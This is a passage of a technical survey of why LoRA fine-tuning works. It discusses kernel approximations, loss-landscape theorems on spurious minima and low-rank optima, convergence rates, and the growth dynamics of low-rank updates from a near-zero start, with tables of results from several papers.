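They set up the tasks in two ways. With a prompt, the model sees a review followed by "It was" and a blank, and its answer depends on whether "great" or "terrible" fits the blank better. This resembles RoBERTa's pretraining task of filling in missing words. Without a prompt, a new output layer replaces the one from pretraining. The table gives accuracy in percent with 64 examples per label and plain stochastic gradient descent.

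| Task | Fine-tuning, prompt | Kernel, prompt | Fine-tuning, no prompt | Kernel, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 85.6 | 77.7 |
| CR (sentiment of product reviews) | 94.3 | 93.7 | 92.7 | 82.6 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 72.8 | 67.3 | 65.4 | 54.4 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 77.3 | 65.5 | 61.9 | 50.1 |
| TREC (type of question) | 93.2 | 77.8 | 86.8 | 81.9 |

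With a prompt, the kernel almost matches fine-tuning on the sentiment tasks, but without one it trails by eight to ten points. The prompt's wording also matters. When Malladi and colleagues removed "It was" and left only the blank, with 16 examples per label, the kernel's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 88.3% to 78.3%, while fine-tuning lost only about one point. They attribute the kernel's poor result on TREC to that task's prompt, in which only a colon separates the blank from the question. TREC is the only task in the table on which the kernel did better without the prompt, which supports their explanation.

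A good score for the kernel shows that a solution exists near the pretrained weights, but fine-tuning may still end up elsewhere. Malladi and colleagues therefore also put the weight change from fine-tuning with Adam into the first-order formula. On SST-2, accuracy was 79.0% before training, 88.6% with the formula and 89.3% for the fine-tuned network, so the formula captured nearly all of the improvement. On SNLI, the figures were 49.8%, 56.9% and 76.9%, so most of the improvement was nonlinear.

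By Malladi and colleagues' count, kernel regression reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned score on 12 of the 14 tasks, and on 8 of those 12, fine-tuning also behaved like kernel regression. They chose the thresholds by hand, and some are lenient. The first-order formula had to recover only half of the improvement, and the kernel counted as fixed if its entries changed by less than 200% on average. On news classification, kernel regression met the 90% threshold, but fine-tuning with Adam did not behave like kernel regression. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the learning rate with the best score was too large for the linear approximation to hold, even though a good solution existed near the pretrained weights.

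Adam also requires a different kernel. Early in training, its steps roughly follow the signs of the gradient entries, so kᵢⱼ becomes ⟨∇fᵢ, sign(∇fⱼ)⟩. This kernel applies only to early training, and Malladi and colleagues cite a result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel describes Adam in general.

QNLI provides the most informative comparison for LoRA. Full fine-tuning scored 72.8% and LoRA at rank 8 scored 73.8%, but kernel regression reached only 67.3% with the full kernel and 66.0% with LoRA's kernel. LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning on a task that neither kernel describes well, so preserving the kernel cannot be the only reason LoRA works.

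### Keeping the product of A and B

Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, use a less drastic approximation. They treat the output as linear in the weight change BA, but do not treat BA as linear in A and B. With s = 1, the output on example i is

fᵢ(W₀) + ⟨Jᵢ, BA⟩,

where Jᵢ is the derivative of the output with respect to W. Now A can learn. The loss is convex in BA but not in the two factors, so local minima become a real possibility.

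Weight decay on A and B effectively penalizes the nuclear norm of BA, the sum of its singular values. It adds (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) to the loss, and the smallest such penalty among all pairs with the same product BA is exactly λ times the nuclear norm. If BA has the singular value decomposition σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, then B with columns √σₖuₖ and A with rows √σₖvₖᵀ attain this minimum, because ‖A‖² and ‖B‖² both equal σ₁ + σ₂ + …. No pair has a smaller penalty, because for any B with columns bₖ and A with rows aₖ, the nuclear norm of BA is at most the sum of the products |bₖ||aₖ|, and each product is at most (|bₖ|² + |aₖ|²)/2.

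The nuclear norm penalty differs from weight decay on ΔW, which penalises the sum of the squared singular values. Updates with singular values (2, 0) and (1, 1) have the same nuclear norm, but their squares sum to 4 and 2, so weight decay penalises the rank-2 update less. The nuclear norm also penalises weak and strong directions at the same rate, which tends to push the weak ones all the way to zero. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, applies weight decay outside its adaptive step, so the equivalence is only approximate there.

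### How high a rank is enough

With N examples and K outputs per example, the linearised loss depends on the update only through KN numbers, the changes in the predictions. Jang and colleagues prove that if a best update exists at all, then there is one whose rank satisfies

r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN.

The proof starts from a best update BA of rank r and replaces it with B(I + tS)A, where S is a symmetric r by r matrix and t is a number. Each prediction changes by t⟨J, BSA⟩, so keeping all the predictions fixed imposes KN linear equations on S. Since S has r(r + 1)/2 free entries, some nonzero S satisfies all the equations whenever r(r + 1)/2 > KN. Moving t away from zero in the right direction eventually makes an eigenvalue of I + tS zero, which lowers the rank by at least one without changing the loss. The weight decay penalty also stays constant, because it changes linearly with t and, since the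 starting update was already the best, a move in either direction cannot reduce it. Repeating the argument lowers the rank until r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN.

Jang and colleagues illustrate the bound with 2 × 2 matrices. Suppose three examples require the diagonal entries to be 1 and 4 and the off-diagonal entries to be x and −x. The determinant is 4 + x², which is never zero, so every solution has rank 2. The bound is also 2, so it cannot be improved in this case. A single S can be used for all the adapted matrices, so the bound does not depend on how many layers LoRA adapts.

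This links few conditions to low rank, which was the missing step in the argument. In the random-slice experiments of Aghajanyan and colleagues, RoBERTa-Large needed 207 trained numbers for the paraphrase task MRPC. If the task imposed 207 linear conditions, a rank of 19 would be enough. But the theorem counts every training example, and for MRPC's 3,700 examples with one output each, it gives a rank of 85.

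### Why training should not get stuck

The second theorem concerns gradient descent. If r(r + 1)/2 > KN, LoRA has no spurious local minima after a small random change to the loss.

Suppose training without weight decay has settled at a point where one of the r column-and-row pairs in B and A is zero. As at the saddle where A and B are both zero, some small change to that pair would lower the loss unless the full gradient were zero. Since training has settled, the full gradient must be zero, and because the linearised loss is convex in W, the point is a global minimum. The remaining step is to rule out settling points that use all r pairs.

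Jang and colleagues add ⟨P, QQᵀ⟩ to the loss, where Q stacks B on top of Aᵀ and P is a random, arbitrarily small positive semidefinite matrix. Another dimension count shows that, with probability one, no settling point uses all r pairs. If the size of P is below τ, training reaches a point whose loss, including weight decay, exceeds the optimum by at most 2τ times the nuclear norm of the best update.

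The theorem does not strictly apply to ordinary LoRA, which has P = 0, though Jang and colleagues argue that spurious minima would be exceptional there too. The result they use to show that plain gradient descent avoids saddles also assumes that all parameters start at random values, but LoRA normally starts with B at exactly zero. They rely on a different result for stochastic gradient descent with added noise.

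Jang and colleagues also bound how much worse the trained model performs on new data than a model with the best possible update. With suitably chosen weight decay, the excess loss is proportional to the nuclear norm of the best update divided by √N. Rank does not appear in this bound, so the protection against overfitting here comes from the small size of the change.

### The numbers in practice

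To test the theory, Jang and colleagues trained a linearised RoBERTa-base on six language tasks with 32 examples and two labels each, so KN = 64. Since 10 × 11/2 = 55 and 11 × 12/2 = 66, the theorem rules out spurious minima from rank 11 upwards. LoRA and full fine-tuning reached the same training loss on these tasks, and on an image task and a speech task. But because the network was linear by construction, these experiments do not test whether real fine-tuning is close to linear.

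Lower ranks took longer to converge. Jang and colleagues suspect that a low rank creates plateaus or saddles that slow gradient descent. If so, a low-rank run may fall short because it needs more steps, even when a good update exists and no local minimum prevents training from reaching it.

For larger datasets, the thresholds soon exceed the ranks used in practice. With 100,000 examples and one output, the existence bound is 446. MultiNLI has 392,702 training examples and three labels, which gives a bound of 1,534, but Hu and colleagues found that rank 1 worked about as well as rank 64 on that task. The bound is even higher for text generation, where K is the size of the vocabulary. Predicting 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives a bound of about 10,000, more than the full rank of a 4096 × 4096 matrix. Like Zeng and Lee's theorem, this one gives a rank that is sufficient but may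 not be necessary. It doesn't explain why rank 8 works on large datasets, probably because it treats the examples as unrelated conditions, when in practice many of them need the same change.

### Holding the network close to its start

The linear approximation is also doubtful for large datasets. Dayi and Chen (2024) object in *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels* that the kernel account is mainly relevant to fine-tuning on a few dozen examples. Malladi and colleagues' scores give this some support. Across the prompted tasks other than TREC, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by an average of 2.3 points with 16 examples per label, 3.2 with 64 and 4.1 with 512.

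One reply is to force the network to stay close. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² that pulls the trainable weights back towards their starting values. Let L bound how fast the training outputs change with the weights, and let E₀ be the size of the initial error. For squared loss and very small steps, the weights at time t have moved by at most

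2LE₀(1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

With the penalty, the distance from the start never exceeds 2LE₀/λ, whereas without it the bound is 2LE₀t, which grows indefinitely. If the network is smooth within a distance R of the start, a penalty of at least λ₀ = 2LE₀/R keeps training inside that region permanently, while a weaker penalty keeps it there only for a limited time. A better pretrained model has a smaller E₀, so it needs a smaller penalty.

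The penalty controls the distance travelled better than it controls the error of the linear approximation. The bound on the difference between the network and its linearised version grows in proportion to training time even when λ is above λ₀. The bound is also positive for a network that is exactly linear, because the proof compares a network trained with the penalty to a linear model trained without it.

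Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base, using AdamW and LoRA at r = 8. They used a selective version of the penalty that switches off where moving away from the starting point still lowers the loss. CoLA tests how well a model judges whether sentences are grammatical.

| Task | Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Distance moved | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
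| CoLA | Gap to linearised model | 1.47 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| CoLA | Accuracy (%) | 79.7 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 79.6 | 74.6 |
| SST-2 | Distance moved | 2.52 | 1.59 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| SST-2 | Gap to linearised model | 2.79 | 3.40 | 3.22 | 2.30 | 1.71 |
| SST-2 | Accuracy (%) | 91.6 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 |

Penalties up to λ = 10 reduce accuracy little or not at all, so good solutions exist close to the start. The gap to the linearised model shrinks much less than the distance from the start. On SST-2, λ = 10 cuts the distance by 87% but the gap by only 17%, and weaker penalties make the gap larger than it is with no penalty. At λ = 50 the gap is smallest, but accuracy falls on both tasks. These results show that the penalty can keep LoRA near its start, but they don't show that ordinary LoRA training stays there.

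The pull towards the starting values also differs from weight decay. LoRA starts A at a random A₀ and B at zero, so the pull keeps A near A₀, as in the kernel account of Malladi and colleagues. Weight decay shrinks A towards zero, which produces the nuclear-norm penalty in the theory of Jang and colleagues.

If the kernel stays roughly fixed, it could help forecast a training run. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed it from 32 examples and used its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to both. For Yelp reviews this took 245 seconds, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours. When they adapted the first and last layers, ranking the four tasks they tried by condition number gave the same order as ranking them by training loss. The forecast was much less useful for choosing which matrices to adapt. On SST-2 the condition number ranged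 from 451 to 6,792 across four choices of matrices, but accuracy varied by less than one percentage point.

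## The view that the loss landscape favours low-rank solutions

The linearised account rules out bad stopping points by assuming that fine-tuning hardly changes the network. The landscape account doesn't need that assumption. It treats the loss as a surface over the entries of A and B, and describes where training can settle and what the update looks like there. The main result is from Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025). *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* proves that, under certain conditions on the curvature of the loss, training near the best update either finds it or ends at a conspicuously different solution.

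Below, Δ is the update BA with s = 1, and σᵢ is the i-th singular value of Δ. Δ⋆ is the best update when the loss includes a nuclear-norm penalty (equivalent to weight decay on A and B), and k is the rank of Δ⋆.

### Stationary points and restricted curvature

At a second-order stationary point, the gradient is zero and the loss does not curve downwards in any direction. Every local minimum is such a point, but some such points are not minima, such as t = 0 for the function t³. Kim and colleagues use the same kind of theorem as Jang and colleagues to show that training, if it converges, almost certainly ends at a second-order stationary point. (For plain gradient descent, this again requires a fully random start, which LoRA does not have.) A theorem about all second-order stationary points therefore covers the points where training can be expected to settle.

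The curvature conditions are weaker than ordinary convexity because they apply only to low-rank updates near Δ⋆. Write G(Δ) for the full gradient at W₀ + Δ. The loss is restricted strongly convex about Δ⋆, with constant α, if

⟨G(Δ) − G(Δ⋆), Δ − Δ⋆⟩ ≥ α‖Δ − Δ⋆‖²

for every Δ of rank at most r within a distance D of Δ⋆. In words, the loss must curve upwards by at least α on average along the straight line from Δ⋆ to any such Δ.

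Restricted smoothness sets an upper limit on curvature. At each of these Δ, the second derivative of the loss in a direction E is at most β‖E‖². This bound only has to hold for directions of the form E = UΔ + ΔV, where U and V are rank-one matrices with norm one. Such directions mix a new column or row direction into those Δ already has. The ratio β/α measures how uneven the curvature is.

### A global minimum or a loud failure

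Kim and colleagues assume that α is positive, β is finite and LoRA's rank r is at least k. They prove that if β < 2α, every second-order stationary point within the distance D is the global minimum. They call the case β < 2α the special regime because few real losses are so evenly curved.

In the generic regime, where β ≥ 2α, there is a second possibility. The point may be a spurious solution, but then Δ has the full rank r, its weakest singular value satisfies σᵣ ≥ (2α/β)σₖ, and

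‖Δ − Δ⋆‖² ≥ (σₖ₊₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (1 − 2ασₖ/(βσᵣ)).

The proof considers the weakest direction of the LoRA update Δ, whose singular value is σᵣ. At a stationary point, the gradient balances the penalty along the directions Δ uses, so any remaining imbalance Z lies along directions it does not use. If Z were large, training could lower the loss by replacing Δ's weakest direction with the strongest direction of Z, since dropping the weakest direction does little harm when σᵣ is small. At a second-order stationary point no such replacement helps, so the largest singular value of Z is at most βσᵣ. If Δ has rank below r, then σᵣ = 0, so Z = 0, and restricted strong convexity implies Δ = Δ⋆.

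For example, take r = 8, k = 3 and β/α = 8. The best update has only three nonzero singular values, whereas in a spurious solution the eighth singular value is at least a quarter of the third, so anyone who inspected them would notice the difference. Kim and colleagues also expect such a solution to be large and to do badly on new data, so they say that LoRA "fails loudly" when it fails.

The claim about rank is firmer than the claim about size. The stated lower bound on ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the right-hand side above minus ‖Δ⋆‖, which can be negative. The inequalities in the proof do imply another limit,

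σᵣ ≥ (α/β)‖Δ − Δ⋆‖² / ‖Δ⋆‖∗,

where ‖·‖∗ is the nuclear norm. This excludes spurious solutions arbitrarily close to zero, but not ones smaller than Δ⋆. With r = 8, β/α = 8 and a rank-one Δ⋆, it would permit a spurious solution about 0.3 times as large as Δ⋆.

The theorem extends to several adapted matrices, each with its own α and β, but a spurious solution is then guaranteed to show the warning signs only in at least one of them. The theorem also holds when the optimum is only approximately low-rank, provided the approximation is very close.

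### Is low rank a property of the task or of the penalty?

The theorem assumes that the penalised loss has an optimum of rank at most r. To check this, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the full query and value matrices of RoBERTa-base on SST-2 film reviews and of a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 images. They applied the nuclear-norm penalty directly, by shrinking all the singular values of the update after each gradient step and setting the smallest ones to zero. The table gives the highest rank among each model's 24 matrices, which are all 768 by 768.

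| Task | λ = 0 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 749 | – | 107 | – | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 752 | 23 | 12 | 4 | 1 | – | – |

Without a penalty, training reached a solution of nearly full rank. This does not show that the tasks need such a high rank, because nothing in unpenalised training favours low-rank updates over others that fit the data. The rank also counts every normalised singular value above 10⁻⁴, so many of the 749 directions could be very weak.

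The low ranks further along the rows are not strong evidence about the tasks either, because a strong enough penalty produces a low-rank optimum on almost any task. At λ = 0.001 the optimum has rank 12 for classifying images into 100 classes and rank 107 for classifying reviews into two, a difference that is hard to explain by the difficulty of the tasks. The rank depends at least partly on how strong the penalty is relative to the loss, and the models and learning rates also differed.

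The accuracy results are more informative. On SST-2, moderate penalties did not reduce test accuracy, so a good update of very low rank exists for that task, and the penalty seems to make it the optimum. On CIFAR-100, the penalty reduced accuracy considerably, and Kim and colleagues left that task out of their later experiments. Low-rank updates might still work well there, because the penalty also shrinks the directions it keeps, which could explain the lower accuracy. For LoRA without weight decay, the theorem still requires an unpenalised optimum of rank at most r, and these experiments do not show that one exists.

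### Measuring the curvature

Kim and colleagues estimated α and β on SST-2 with λ = 0.01, using 1,000 random updates within a distance of 5 from the optimum. They did this only for the last layer's query and value matrices because the estimation takes a lot of compute. These figures are for the value matrix, where the ratio was larger.

| Rank r | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.0061 | 0.0029 | 0.0002 | −0.0445 |
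| β | 0.0492 | 0.0539 | 0.0726 | 0.3371 |
| β/α | 8.0 | 18.7 | 321 | – |

The estimates fall in the generic regime up to rank 32, but at rank 64 α is negative, so the theorem no longer applies. The estimates are also optimistic because α is a minimum over all permitted updates and β is a maximum, so a random sample can only overestimate α and underestimate β. At rank 8, the updates to one matrix have over 12,000 degrees of freedom, so 1,000 samples could easily miss the worst cases.

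Kim and colleagues suggest that the loss landscape is more favourable at lower ranks. However, the constants α and β must hold over a larger set of updates as r increases, so by definition α cannot rise and β cannot fall. The change in these constants therefore doesn't show that training goes worse at rank 64.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, reach the opposite conclusion about rank. They prove that extra rank can compensate for uneven curvature. With somewhat stricter definitions of α and β, which bound the curvature in every low-rank direction, no spurious local minima remain once

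r/k > (β/α − 1)².

At β/α = 2 this requires only r > k, which is where Kim and colleagues' special regime ends. The required rank grows quickly with the ratio. Kim and colleagues' estimate at rank 8, together with the optimum of rank 3 at λ = 0.01, gives a required rank of about 148. But increasing the rank also changes the ratio. At rank 16 the same calculation gives a required rank of about 940, more than a 768 by 768 matrix can have, and by rank 64 α is negative. Raising the rank can satisfy the theorem's condition only if the curvature stays roughly constant as the rank rises, and in these measurements it does not.

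Zhang and colleagues also explain how the training data affect α. A direction uvᵀ contributes curvature only if some examples have layer inputs that point partly along v and changing the layer's output along u affects the predictions. With the usual cross-entropy loss, examples on which the model is confident add little curvature. If the model gives its top answer a probability of 1 − p, the curvature from first-order changes in the output has a weight of at most 2p, or 0.02 at 99% confidence. The condition α > 0 may therefore become harder to satisfy as training succeeds.

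In experiments, they adapted a single query matrix at ranks from 1 to 512. On MultiNLI, validation accuracy rose from 62.0% at rank 4 to 67.0% at rank 256, but on CIFAR-100 it rose only from 73.9% to 74.2%. The MultiNLI result fits the theory, but a higher rank also lets the update represent better solutions, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Rank mattered more here than in Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 experiments, probably because LoRA adapted only one matrix in the whole model, rather than two in every layer.

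### Why training should avoid the bad solutions

Even if the curvature conditions hold, the theorem does not determine which kind of solution training reaches in the generic regime. Kim and colleagues argue that starting from zero and using weight decay steer training towards the good kind, but they do not prove this and leave a rigorous analysis to future work.

The first part of the argument is that the global minimum should be nearer to the starting point, Δ = 0, than any large spurious solution, because a good fine-tuning update should be small. Weight decay bounds the distance to the global minimum Δ⋆. The penalised loss at Δ⋆ cannot exceed its value at zero, so λ‖Δ⋆‖∗ is at most the loss of the pretrained model. But this bound is loose. If the pretrained model's loss were 0.3, λ = 0.01 would give ‖Δ⋆‖∗ ≤ 30, while Kim and colleagues checked the curvature only within a distance of 5.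 Starting closer to one solution also does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches it.

The second part is that weight decay favours low rank. For deep networks without nonlinearities, Kim and colleagues cite a theorem by Wang and Jacot, in which stochastic gradient descent with weight decay can jump from a high-rank critical point to a lower-rank one but never back. For LoRA itself they prove a lemma. If the update converges under training with batch size b and learning rate η, then after scaling to size one it lies within any chosen distance τ of a matrix whose rank is at most

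b log(τ/4) / log(1 − ηλ).

With b = 128, η = 0.005, λ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, this is more than nine million. We therefore can't use the lemma to conclude anything about a 768 by 768 matrix, let alone a rank-8 update to one.

The experimental evidence is also limited. Kim and colleagues trained LoRA at rank 8 on SST-2 from the standard start and from four starts in which both factors were random. Training reached a good solution from the standard start and the three smaller random starts. Training from the largest random start, with entries drawn from N(0, 1/5), got stuck at a large, high-rank update that did badly on test data.

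This result matches the description of a loud failure, but the run began far outside the region the theorem covers. The starting product BA has a size of about 87 in each matrix if 1/5 is the standard deviation, or about 430 if it is the variance, while the curvature measurements extend only to a distance of 5. Adding that much noise to 24 pretrained matrices also damages the network, which alone could explain the poor result. The three smaller random starts are better evidence for the theory's optimistic conclusion, since they suggest that LoRA still works on this task when it starts well away from zero.

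### What a frozen network can distinguish

Both Kim and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues assume that a low-rank optimum exists. In *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape*, Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to derive one from the structure of the network. Suppose LoRA adapts one layer, and let H be the n by N matrix whose columns are that layer's inputs on the N training examples. The earlier layers are frozen, so H stays fixed during training, and the update Δ affects the loss only through the product ΔH. Two updates with the same ΔH give the same predictions on the training data, so the nuclear-norm penalty favours the one with the smaller nuclear norm.

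Nguyen-Chi and colleagues define the bottleneck rank as the dimension of the set of all possible products ΔH, which is m·rank(H). They prove that some global minimum has a rank r satisfying

r(r + 1)/2 ≤ m·rank(H).

The proof uses a dimension-counting argument similar to that of Jang and colleagues, but without a linear approximation. The limit also stops growing with the number of examples once they span the layer's input space.

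For a large layer, though, the limit is too high to be useful. With m = n = rank(H) = 4096, the right-hand side is 16,777,216, which allows a rank of up to 5,792. A 4096 × 4096 matrix cannot have a rank above 4,096 anyway, so the theorem adds no restriction.

The single-layer bound is never tighter than a much simpler one. Let P be the projection onto the span of H's columns. Replacing Δ with ΔP leaves ΔH unchanged and does not increase the nuclear norm, so some optimum has rank at most c = min(m, rank(H)). Since c(c + 1)/2 ≤ c² ≤ m·rank(H), the dimension count always permits a rank of at least c.

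The bottleneck argument is also hard to combine with restricted strong convexity. If rank(H) is less than n, some rank-one updates do not change the training loss, so α cannot be positive when r is greater than k. Kim and colleagues' theorem then requires inputs that span the whole input space, and for such inputs the bottleneck argument gives no useful limit on the rank.

Attention layers allow tighter bounds. Each attention head compares a query at one position with the keys at other positions, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. Adding the same constant to all the scores for one query does not change the weights, so each example with q key positions constrains the query update in at most q − 1 dimensions. The network uses the values only after averaging them with the attention weights and multiplying by a frozen output matrix, so changes to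 the value matrix that disappear in these steps cannot affect the loss.

The resulting limit on the rank of a head's query update is the smallest of four numbers: the head's dimension, the ranks of the query and key inputs, and the sum of q − 1 over all examples. This can be informative for small datasets. But the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B has heads of dimension 128, and seven 20-word examples already give a sum of 7 × 19 = 133 if each word is one position. If the inputs are also varied enough, the limit is 128, which already applies to any update because the head's query matrix has only 128 rows.

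Nguyen-Chi and colleagues tested the threshold on this model by adapting one head's query matrix in each of two layers. In both a small-data and a large-data setting, ranks below the estimated threshold gave higher training losses. Ranks at or above it had almost identical loss curves and approached the loss of full fine-tuning. The theorem guarantees only that the threshold rank is enough, so it does not predict the higher losses below it. Those higher losses may depend on adapting so little of the network, since other layers could not make up for a restricted update.

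### A failure that is not loud

Nguyen-Chi and colleagues also prove that, if r is large enough, an arbitrarily small random change to the penalty leaves no stationary point that uses all r directions. This would rule out the full-rank failures that Kim and colleagues describe, but for a single 4096 × 4096 layer with full-rank inputs, r must again exceed 5,792.

Even where the theorem applies, the remaining stationary points need not be good. Nguyen-Chi and colleagues prove that for every LoRA rank r ≥ 2 and every positive amount of weight decay, there is a smooth loss for which A = B = 0 is a spurious local minimum. In their example, Δ is a single number t, and the loss before weight decay is a multiple of (t² − 1)². If the multiple is large enough, the best solutions are near t = 1 and t = −1. But the loss has zero slope at t = 0, so B receives no gradient from the standard start and stays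 at zero, while weight decay shrinks A to zero.

This failure is as quiet as possible, because the update has rank zero and size zero. The example does not contradict Kim and colleagues, because it violates restricted strong convexity over any region that includes both t = 0 and t = 1. It is also contrived, because it needs pretrained weights at which the new task's loss has zero gradient.

A milder version of the same problem requires only strong weight decay. If σ₁(G) is the largest singular value of the full gradient at the pretrained weights, then near zero the penalised loss changes by at least about

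(λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) − σ₁(G)‖A‖‖B‖.

This is positive whenever λ > σ₁(G), which makes A = B = 0 a local minimum. Weight decay can then prevent LoRA from reaching any better solutions farther away.

### How fast gradient descent converges

The results so far describe where training can stop but not how long it takes. Standard convergence proofs assume that the gradient changes at a limited rate, but LoRA breaks this assumption even when the original loss satisfies it. With the loss (ba − 1)²/2, for example, the curvature in b is a², which has no upper limit. Earlier proofs avoided this problem by assuming that A and B stay bounded or that only one of them is trained at a time.

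Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent*, remove these restrictions. They assume only that the original loss has a lower bound and that the full gradient changes by at most L ≥ 1 times the change in the weights. At each step they choose the learning rate

η = min{1, 1/(4√2 L(‖A‖² + ‖B‖² + ‖G‖))},

where G is the full gradient at the current weights. Each step then lowers the loss by at least η/4 times the squared size of the gradient with respect to A and B. The total decrease cannot exceed the gap between the starting loss and its lower bound. Adding up the steps shows that the smallest squared gradient seen so far is at most four times this gap divided by the sum of the learning rates.

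Convergence also requires that the learning rates not shrink so fast that their sum stays finite. Mu and Klabjan prove that ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. At worst, the learning rate therefore falls like 1/t and its sum over T steps grows like log T, so the smallest squared gradient shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of 1/log T. This bound falls so slowly that halving its value at 1,000 steps takes a million steps in total. If the factors stay bounded, the rate improves to 1/T, the usual one for gradient descent, and halving the bound takes only twice as many steps.

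LoRA's rank does not appear explicitly in either rate. Neither rate guarantees a good solution, since a small gradient can also mean that training is near a saddle or a spurious minimum. Mu and Klabjan point out that LoRA may converge to the stationary point at A = B = 0, however far away the best weights are. Their proof covers gradient descent on the whole dataset. It does not cover Adam, and they leave stochastic gradient descent as an open question.

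The slow case can occur in practice. When Mu and Klabjan trained a linear classifier on image features for 1,000 epochs, the loss levelled off early but the factors kept growing. In ResNet-18, a small image network, the growth stopped. They also fine-tuned TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, at rank 32. When A started with a standard deviation of 0.001, learning rates based on their rule gave faster and more stable training than constant ones. With a standard deviation of 1/32, most of this advantage disappeared, because the factors were already so large that their size hardly changed, which kept the learning rate nearly constant. A run of ordinary length could then appear to converge at the faster 1/T rate even if the factors would eventually grow without limit.

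## How the update grows from a near-zero start

When the random entries of A are small, LoRA's standard initialization is close to the saddle at A = B = 0, and Mu and Klabjan's convergence rates do not rule out training remaining near it for a long time. Simple models whose training paths can be solved exactly suggest that training leaves the saddle quickly. In these models the factors grow exponentially, fastest in the directions where the weights must change most, so the update has low rank for much of training even if nothing in the loss favours low rank.

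### One number in each factor

Let each factor be a single number, and suppose the pretrained weight needs to change by δ > 0. The loss is ½(δ − ba)², and training starts from a = ε and b = 0. Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, with time t equal to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Under gradient flow,

da/dt = b(δ − ba) and db/dt = a(δ − ba).

While ba is much smaller than δ, the bracket is close to δ. The sum a + b then grows as εe^(δt) and the difference a − b shrinks as εe^(−δt), so

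a = ε cosh(δt) and b = ε sinh(δt).

The factor that started at zero soon catches up with the other one, and both then grow exponentially. Their product, ba, is (ε²/2) sinh(2δt). For δ = 1, this formula predicts that ba reaches 0.5 at t = 4.95 if ε = 0.01, and at t = 9.56 if ε = 0.0001. Starting 100 times smaller therefore delays this by only 4.6 units of time, the natural logarithm of 100. The exact equations, which include the slowdown as ba approaches δ, give 5.30 and 9.90, with the same gap.

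Because a² and b² both grow at the rate 2ab(δ − ba), their difference a² − b² stays at its initial value, ε². With δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, training ends with a and b both within 0.00003 of 1. With ε = 10, it ends with b near 0.1 and a at 10.0005, so a has hardly moved. This matches the linearised account, in which A stays at its random start and only B learns. The product then approaches its target as δ(1 − e^(−ε²t)), at a rate that does not depend on δ. Strong and weak changes therefore proceed at the same relative speed when the start is large, and at different relative speeds only when it is small.

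In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved these equations for linear networks with one hidden layer in the case a = b. The product then follows an S-shaped curve, with a long plateau followed by a rapid rise. LoRA starts with b = 0 instead, but the difference between the factors shrinks so quickly that the later part of the curve is nearly the same.

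### From one direction to many

Now let A and B be matrices and let D be the change the weights need, so that the loss is ½‖D − BA‖². Write D as δ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + δ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, its singular value decomposition. Near zero the equations become dB/dt ≈ DAᵀ and dA/dt ≈ BᵀD, and from the standard start their solution is

Avᵢ ≈ cosh(δᵢt)A₀vᵢ and Bᵀuᵢ ≈ sinh(δᵢt)A₀vᵢ.

Each singular direction follows its own copy of the scalar model. For another smooth loss, −sG takes the place of D at first, so the early growth rates are s times the singular values of the full gradient G. (*LoRA-One* builds its informed start on this alignment with the first full gradient.)

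*Uniform Spectral Growth and Convergence of Muon in LoRA-Style Matrix Factorization* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a 60 by 70 matrix D of rank 5. With one factor starting at zero and the other random with ε = 0.001, gradient descent found the singular directions one after another, from strongest to weakest. If A₀ is aligned with these directions, the scalar model predicts that each one reaches half its target at roughly t = ln(4δ/ε²)/(2δ).

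| Singular value of D | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach half the target | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 10.6 |

When the strongest direction is halfway to its target, the second has reached only about 0.25% of its own, so BA is close to a rank-one matrix. With ε = 0.00001, the second direction would be at 0.008% at that point. A smaller start slightly delays growth in every direction but makes the directions grow much more separately in time.

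This separation does not require a specially aligned start. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) proves that, for factorisations of symmetric matrices, training from a general small start includes a period for each k when the product stays close to the best rank-k approximation of the target.

If D has more directions than the rank r allows, training converges to the strongest r. Saxe and colleagues note that training could in principle stop at any r of them, but every choice other than the strongest r is unstable. A run may stay near one of these other choices for a while, but small deviations grow and eventually move it away.

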